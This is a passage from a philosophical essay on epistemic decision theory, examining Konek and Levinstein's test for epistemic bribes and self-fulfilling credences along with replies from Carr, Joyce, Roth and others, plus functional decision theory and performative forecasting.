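Konek and Levinstein's test applies to Embezzlement and Arrogance, the two cases that divide the causal and evidential theories, although they do not analyse either case. They say that an agent who estimates inaccuracy must use any information she has about her own credences, and this is enough to reach a verdict.

Suppose that Charlie's colleague never mispredicts her beliefs. If she takes the bribe and denies his guilt, she can infer from her own credences that he left the files alone and that every statement in them is true. She also has conclusive evidence that he is guilty. She should therefore estimate the inaccuracy of having credence 1 in all of these propositions as 0, and that of her own state as 1. Both the estimates and the verdict are the same as in Emily's case. If Charlie instead has credence 1 in his guilt, she can infer that he scrambled the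 files, and she passes the test only if she has credence 1/2 in each statement.

The causal theory rejects only Charlie's bribe, but the test also rejects Emily's, because whether a belief fits the facts doesn't depend on how it is connected to them. Konek and Levinstein judge acts causally, so the best act and the best state don't conflict for Charlie. If she had taken the bribe, she could raise her credence in the colleague's guilt to 1 without making any statement in the files false.

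Dean's case has the same numbers as Alice's. If his credence that he is arrogant is 0.8, his evidence about himself makes the probability 0.2, so he ought to prefer a credence of 0.2 to his own. Only a credence of 1/2 passes. But Deference to Chance can't give this verdict. Dean already is or isn't arrogant, so the chance is 1 or 0, and he doesn't know which. A credence of 0.8 looks best by his own credences. It fails only because he ought to have considered what it reveals about him, so here too the verdict depends on a claim about evidence that the theory doesn't supply.

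Once Greaves adds the process of deliberation to her causal theory, it gives the same verdicts as Konek and Levinstein's theory on Promotion, Embezzlement and Arrogance. The advantage of their theory must therefore come from Imps, where their test rejects the bribe, and from Leap, where it allows Bob to be unsure.

### When every credence is irrational

In a variation that Konek and Levinstein call Promotion\*, the boss is certain to promote Alice if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and certain not to if it is 1/2 or higher. Every credence she could have is irrational. For example, if her credence is 0.4, she knows she will be promoted, so she ought to prefer credence 1, and if it is 1/2, she knows she won't be, so she ought to prefer credence 0.

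In the original case, Alice's chance falls smoothly as her credence rises, so the two must be equal at some point. In Promotion\*, the chance jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals the credence that produces it. Promotion\* still has a best act, adopting credence 1/2, which gives an inaccuracy of 0.25. Any other credence would be more than 1/2 away from the truth.

Giving up coherence does not help. Carr describes a nearly identical case in which you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at most 0.5. The most accurate credences are 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, which have an inaccuracy score of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for credences of 0.5 in each. Michael Caie concluded from cases like this that it can be rational to be incoherent. But someone with those credences knows that she will succeed, so by Konek and Levinstein's test she ought to prefer credence 1 in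 success, which makes her irrational too.

Konek and Levinstein accept that some situations make epistemic rationality impossible, and argue that the same is true of practical rationality. In their example, Shifty Deposits, Betsy can press one of two buttons, each of which puts money in her bank account. Sensors in the buttons detect her preferences and set the amounts accordingly.

| Betsy's preference | Button A pays | Button B pays |
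|---|---|---|
| A over B | $50 | $100 |
| B over A | $100 | $50 |
| Neither | $10 | $0 |

If she prefers A, B would pay more, and if she prefers B, A would pay more. If she has no preference, A would pay more, so she ought to prefer A. Her preferences are irrational whatever they are, and Konek and Levinstein attribute this to the world rather than to the theory of rationality.

The comparison shows that such dilemmas, if they exist, are not peculiar to belief, but it gives little reason to think that they exist. It assumes that Betsy should prefer whichever button would pay more given her current preferences, which is the practical counterpart of the standard applied to Alice. Anyone who thinks that rationality always permits some option will reject both verdicts. Betsy is also better off than Alice in one respect. She can set aside what to prefer and ask which button to press, and that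 question has an answer whatever her preferences are. The test gives Alice no further guidance about her credence.

A better argument for accepting the dilemma is that it follows from assumptions many philosophers already make. If Alice knows her own credence, she knows the chance that she will be promoted. The Principal Principle requires her credence to match that chance, and no credence does. To avoid the dilemma, we would have to let her have credence 1/2 in something she knows has no chance of happening, or deny that she knows exactly what her credence is. The second option is fairly plausible. If she can't tell whether her credence is 1/2 or very slightly lower, and thinks the two equally likely, her estimate of the chance is 1/2. A credence of 1/2 then no longer conflicts with anything she knows. So the dilemma may result at least partly from the assumption of perfect self-knowledge.

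Even if the dilemma is real and every credence is irrational, the theory could still measure how far each credence falls short of the state Alice ought to prefer. The shortfall is 1 for credence 0, 0.36 for credence 0.4, and 0.25 for credence 1/2, the smallest available. Konek and Levinstein don't take this step, but it fits their view that states of belief are better or worse according to their accuracy.

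### Whether the theory guides anyone

Konek and Levinstein acknowledge that their theory identifies when Emily, Bob or Alice is in a bad state but doesn't specify exactly what each should do. One might object that epistemic decision theory should guide action, since that is the main purpose of practical decision theory. They answer that people are epistemically irrational because of the state they are in, whatever they did to get there. But they add that we can call an epistemic act rational in a loose sense if it leads to a state that passes the test. In that sense, Emily should refuse the bribe, Alice should adopt credence 1/2, and Bob may adopt any credence.

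This test yields definite advice for Emily and Alice but none for Bob, and in Promotion\* it rules out everything Alice could do. The advice also doesn't come from the agent's own preferences between states. If Alice has credence 0.2, she most prefers having credence 0.8, but acting on that preference would leave her as badly off as before. To discover that she should move to 1/2, she has to work out what her chance of promotion would be at each of the other credences and see which credence would match the resulting chance. Konek and Levinstein can allow her to do this, because she would be predicting which states will pass the test, not scoring them by their effects. But she can't get usable advice from the theory by comparing states only with the world as it is now.

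## Objections, rival answers and the wider dispute over decision theory

According to accuracy-first epistemology, we should be coherent and follow the evidence because doing so gets us closer to the truth. But on Konek and Levinstein's theory, Emily is rational only if she turns down an offer that she knows would get her closer to the truth. Most people want this verdict, but the theory may no longer be able to justify it by appeal to accuracy.

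### Norms that forgo accuracy

Carr raises this problem for any rule that rates credences by how well they fit the world as it is, rather than as it would be if you had them. She calls such rules nonconsequentialist. She prefers them to the alternatives because they don't conflict with coherence or conditionalization, but she denies that the aim of accuracy can justify them. In her handstand case, a nonconsequentialist rule lets you keep a credence of 0.5 in success, even though you can be sure that certainty would have been more accurate.

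Carr also argues that these rules don't measure the expected accuracy of anyone's credences. If you know something's value, its expected value for you should be the same. You know that becoming certain of the handstand would make you perfectly accurate. But if your credence in success is 0.5, the unconditional formula gives certainty an expected inaccuracy of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The second term represents a case that can't happen, in which you are certain and fail. Carr concludes that the formula scores credence functions as mathematical objects, which exist whether or not they describe anyone's state of mind. This leaves open why people should care about the scores.

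Konek and Levinstein reply that epistemic norms are means to states of belief that are valuable because they fit the world. They compare this to buying your partner a birthday present. You could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks, or you could pay attention to her and buy what you think she currently wants most. Unless you know what she wants, the pill will probably produce a better match. But paying attention is still a good means to giving good presents, because it produces a match in the right way, by fitting the present to her desire. Similarly, they say, epistemic norms help us fit our credences to the world, though by following them we sometimes miss out on accuracy we could get by making the world fit our credences.

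The analogy shows that you can want a present to match your partner's desires and still care how the match comes about. But the pill is easy to fault, because her desires matter to you whether or not your present satisfies them. If accuracy is the fundamental epistemic good, it is harder to say what is wrong with getting it by changing the world. Changing her desires may also be fine in other cases. Suppose she doesn't want a dog now, but you know she would love one within a week of getting it. The dog might be a better present than anything she wants today, and you wouldn't have to drug her. Bob's certainty that he will clear the chasm seems more like the dog than the pill.

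Carr also objects to separating acts from states. Joyce had defended the separation by imagining a pill that makes you take only one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist can advise you to take the pill beforehand and still call your later choice irrational. Carr replies that this works only if something is wrong with the state you end up in. In the handstand case, certainty of success is coherent and turns out true. The only possible fault is that you may have violated conditionalization to reach it, so anyone using this defence must both recommend and condemn the same change of mind. Konek and Levinstein avoid this contradiction only because their test doesn't penalize how you reached the state.

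Konek and Levinstein's theory preserves the usual arguments for coherence. Carr (2019) argues that the accuracy-based cases for coherence, conditionalization and the Principal Principle succeed only if epistemic decision theory is nonconsequentialist. For example, when the mind-reader rewards incoherent credences, a coherent rival still beats them if we hold the truth of X fixed, as Konek and Levinstein do when comparing states. They can also keep strict propriety, which fails in cases like the handstand if credences are rated by their effects. In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) argue that propriety can't be part of epistemic decision theory as they think it should be understood, and that philosophers have conflated two projects under that name. Konek and Levinstein also distinguish two projects, but they assign epistemic rationality to the one in which propriety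 holds.

### Is the theory still consequentialist?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* distinguishes unrestricted theories, which count all of a belief's effects, from restricted ones, which leave out some or all of them. Its examples of restricted theories include Isaac Levi's theory of when scientists should accept a hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis is more probable and more informative than a second, but only people who accept the second can join a valuable research project. Levi's theory ignores the project and favours the first hypothesis. The entry treats it as an open question whether restricted theories are really consequentialist.

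Sylvan is less patient in *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays. He objects that the collection's editors are willing to call a theory consequentialist even if it considers only some consequences. If a further rule about duty selects which consequences count, he says, the theory isn't consequentialist. Konek and Levinstein have an answer to this kind of charge. They hold that the good fully determines the right, since a state's rationality depends on how its estimated value compares with that of other states. They start with the claim that accuracy is what makes a belief good, rather than starting with all the effects of a belief and adding a rule that excludes some.

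But leaving out a belief's effects on other things doesn't remove Emily's bribe. Her credences about the ten summerhouse children belong to the same state as her credence about the child in front of her, and that state would be more accurate if she took the bribe than if she refused. So a theory that ignored everything outside her state of mind could still favour the bribe, provided it scored each state by the accuracy it would have if she were in it. Konek and Levinstein get their verdict by scoring the bribed state in a world where she isn't in it. This is a bigger departure from consequentialism than Levi's, because consequentialists normally care about the value you would get if you took an option.

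### Other ways to deal with bribes

Greaves concluded that the ordinary notion of epistemic rationality isn't consequentialist. One way to build on this is to add a side-constraint, a limit on what you may do in pursuit of a goal. For example, many people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Emily would then be allowed to pursue accuracy only by choosing among credences that respect her evidence about the child in front of her. This rules out the bribe no matter how many children are in the summerhouse. But it also assumes that credences should respect the evidence, which accuracy-first epistemology was supposed to explain.

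Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, goes further and denies that facts about what we ought to believe rest on the value of being in certain cognitive states. He thinks that theories which put the good first lead to implausible trade-offs in epistemology, as they often do in ethics. In a companion paper he suggests that epistemic norms depend on the evidence we already have, or on how our beliefs fit together, and not on the results of believing. On this view Emily's bribe is not a puzzle. But we then need another account of why evidence and coherence matter, because the theorems about accuracy no longer supply one.

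Pettigrew rejects Konek and Levinstein's reply and accepts that Emily should take the bribe. According to Sylvan, he argues that epistemic rationality must approve of trade-offs to have any normative significance, and he offers empirical evidence to explain away our reluctance to accept them. On his account, we are reluctant because we judge beliefs by whether the evidence supports them, which usually works well but misleads us about bribes. His view keeps the simple link between rationality and accuracy, but it implies that Emily's refusal, which looks very sensible, is a mistake.

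Daniel Singer's 2023 book *Right Belief and True Belief* defends trade-offs partly by pointing to ones we already accept. The BJPS Review of Books describes his example of a seven-year-old who is interested in spaceship design but can't yet understand relativity. We think it right to teach her Newtonian mechanics because it will help her form better beliefs later. This is a good example of giving up some accuracy now for more later, but the judgement is about an act, teaching. Konek and Levinstein could agree that the act is right and still deny that the child's false beliefs fit the world.

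In a 2018 chapter, Joyce limits where the consequentialist test applies. His slogan is that credences are "for using, not for choosing". We use them to estimate truth-values and to decide which bets to accept, and he thinks it makes sense to evaluate a choice of credences by accuracy only if the person is committed to using them in these ways. Someone who takes the bribe would still want to bet that there is a child in front of her, so her credence of 0 is a sham. To make this precise, Joyce requires that no other credences look better when you suppose that you will adopt the ones you are considering. If Emily supposes that she will take the bribe, certainty about all eleven children looks better, just as it does on Konek and Levinstein's test.

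Joyce's version explains what is odd about the bribe without relying on direction of fit. It works less well if Emily really can make herself believe that there is no child, and would bet accordingly, because that belief would be mad but not a sham. His requirement also excludes people who are unsure what their own credences are. If you suppose that you will have certain credences and be unsure that you have them, a state that adds certainty about this will look more accurate. But being a little unsure of your own credences seems neither fake nor irrational.

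### Roth's reply

Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, replies directly to Konek and Levinstein. He argues that you should believe what it would be best to believe, but that causing other good beliefs doesn't make a belief better. On his view, Emily shouldn't believe that there is no child in front of her, because that belief would be false, and its effect on the other children doesn't count in its favour.

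Roth thinks Konek and Levinstein's theory requires beliefs that undermine themselves. Suppose all the evidence indicates that your friend Artie is a murderer, but you don't believe it, and you know that you don't. You then have excellent evidence for the claim "Artie is a murderer and I don't believe he is." But if you came to believe this claim, you would believe that he is a murderer, so its second half would be false.

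Suppose your evidence supports Artie's guilt to degree 0.9. Konek and Levinstein's formula gives the highest rating to a state with credence 0.9 in the whole conjunction. But if you moved into that state, you would know that you believed in his guilt, and you ought then to prefer a state with credence 0 in the conjunction. The self-undermining belief therefore never passes their test. You most prefer it only before you have it, just as Alice most prefers credence 0.8 when her credence is 0.2. Roth's objection works if you should believe whatever you ought to prefer at the moment, but not if you should believe whatever you could rationally believe once you believed it. Konek and Levinstein's remarks about which states to occupy allow both readings.

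Roth's other objection is about desires. He imagines putting presents in numbered boxes, with a pile of mud plainly visible in the first. If you desire the mud, he will put all the good presents in the even-numbered boxes, and you will be able to desire the right things from then on. Otherwise he will distribute the presents at random. It seems wrong to desire the mud, just as it seems wrong for Emily to deny what she sees. But Roth says Konek and Levinstein must accept this bribe, because desires have the opposite direction of fit from beliefs.

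This is too quick, because their theory of practical good evaluates acts and doesn't say when a desire is good. They could add that desires are good when their objects are good, and reject the mud. But then their reason for rejecting a bribe would have nothing to do with fitting the mind to the world, and a similar reason might explain Emily's case too.

On Roth's own view, beliefs are judged one at a time, which is a problem for accuracy-first epistemology. Credence 0.6 in both a proposition and its negation has a higher total inaccuracy than 0.5 in each. But taken separately, each credence of 0.6 is more accurate than 0.5 if its proposition is true and less accurate if it is false. The argument against incoherence relies on total inaccuracy, which also makes Emily's bribe possible.

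### Death in Damascus and Promotion\*

Roth holds that if you should do something, that must still be true once you do it. The man in Death in Damascus can't find a choice that meets this condition. Suppose he can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, that surviving is worth 1 and dying 0, and that Death's predictions are always right. If his credence that he will go to Aleppo is p, his credence that Death will be waiting there is also p. On the causal theory, his credence about Death's location stays fixed while he compares the cities, so going has an expected value of 1 − p and staying has one of p.

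In Promotion\*, any credence Alice has likewise makes another look better. Konek and Levinstein don't discuss Death in Damascus, so the resemblance is only structural. It arises because both comparisons hold the world fixed, while learning which option you have taken changes what you think that world is like. The cases are alike in this way even though the man's choice is only evidence of Death's prediction, while Alice's credence causes the boss's decision. The causal theory holds Death's location fixed because the man can't affect it, whereas Konek and Levinstein hold Alice's prospects fixed because they think her influence on them is irrelevant to how well her beliefs fit the world.

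The man's deliberation can at least settle at p = 1/2, where the cities look equally good, though once he sets off for either he will wish he had chosen the other. Alice has no such point in Promotion\*. Betsy's choice of buttons in Shifty Deposits is closer to the Damascus case in one way, since she too is choosing between two acts, but her preferences cause the payments.

### Levinstein's later work

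Levinstein has since defended a different theory of action, functional decision theory, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), written with Nate Soares. The theory has been influential in agent foundations, the study of how idealised agents should reason and choose. On this theory, you treat your choice as the output of a decision procedure and ask which output would have the best results. If someone has predicted your choice by working through the same procedure, you suppose that their prediction changes with your choice, even though they made it earlier and you can't cause it to change.

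If Death predicted the man in this way, supposing that the man goes to Aleppo means supposing that Death goes there too. The man dies in either city, so leaning towards one no longer makes the other look better, and if the journey costs anything he should stay at home. The same reasoning favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theory therefore resembles the evidential theory, but it doesn't count every correlation. If an act is only a symptom of some condition, and nothing has computed the agent's procedure, it recommends the same act as the causal theory.

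Functional decision theory is about acts, but Charlie's case shows what would happen if it were extended to credences. If her colleague predicted her beliefs by reproducing her reasoning, she should suppose that the files are intact if she denies his guilt. With more than four statements in the files, she should then take the bribe, as she should under evidential epistemic decision theory. The extended theory would therefore protect epistemic rationality from bribes less well than the causal version, under which Charlie should at least refuse this one.

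Functional decision theory also conflicts with Konek and Levinstein's account of action in the earlier paper. They said that acts are good for their causal influence on the world, but functional decision theory sometimes recommends acts with worse causal effects than the alternatives. Their account of belief doesn't depend on this claim, so someone could replace the causal measure of an act's value with a functional one and still judge belief states by their fit to the world as it is.

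Levinstein hasn't moved towards the evidential theory, though. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, he and Yoaav Isaacs take up David Lewis's charge that the theory recommends managing the news, choosing acts for what they reveal instead of what they achieve. They agree with Lewis but think that Newcomb's problem doesn't establish the charge, because functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, for different reasons, so they offer a new case. This bears on Konek and Levinstein's preference for the causal measure of an act's value over the evidential one, the part of their argument that the sniper story left weak.

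*Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, also by Isaacs and Levinstein, is closer in structure to the problem of belief. They propose that agents should maximise expected utility conditional on their actual decision situation, including their actual credences, even if they can't tell what those credences are. A similar change to the test for beliefs would affect Promotion\*, where the dilemma seemed to go away if Alice was slightly unsure of her own credence. If her actual credence is 1/2 and we evaluate her conditional on it, her chance is 0 and the dilemma returns.

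The unconditional formula also runs into trouble when people are unsure of their own credences. In an example of Carr's, you think it equally likely that you will or won't have a particular credence tomorrow. Under the formula, being sure that you will have it has an expected inaccuracy of 0.5, while being half-confident has one of 0.25. Yet anyone who had that credence and was sure she had it would be exactly right. Carr points out that the formula can even favour being certain of something while also being certain that you don't believe it. Konek and Levinstein rule this out by assuming that people know their own credences, so dropping the assumption would require more than a small adjustment to their theory.

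### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

People who pay forecasters face a version of the same problem. A strictly proper score normally rewards honest forecasts, but a public forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose that when a well-known analyst announces probability p that a bank will fail, worried depositors make the chance of failure 0.4 + 0.4p. A forecast of 2/3 is exactly right, because it makes the chance 2/3, and its expected Brier score is about 0.222. But if she announces a probability of 1, the chance rises to only 0.8, yet her expected score improves to 0.2.

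Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and colleagues study such incentives in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023). They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once she has made it, and show that the best-scoring forecast generally isn't one. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design scores that bring the best forecast as close as they like to a fixed point, but they show that this can't be done in general for questions with more than two possible answers. In their terms, every credence is a fixed point for Bob, only 1/2 is for Alice, and Promotion\* has none. Unlike Bob and Alice, an analyst can announce one probability and believe another. If she only wants a good score, she should announce that the bank will certainly fail while believing there is a 20% chance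 that it won't.
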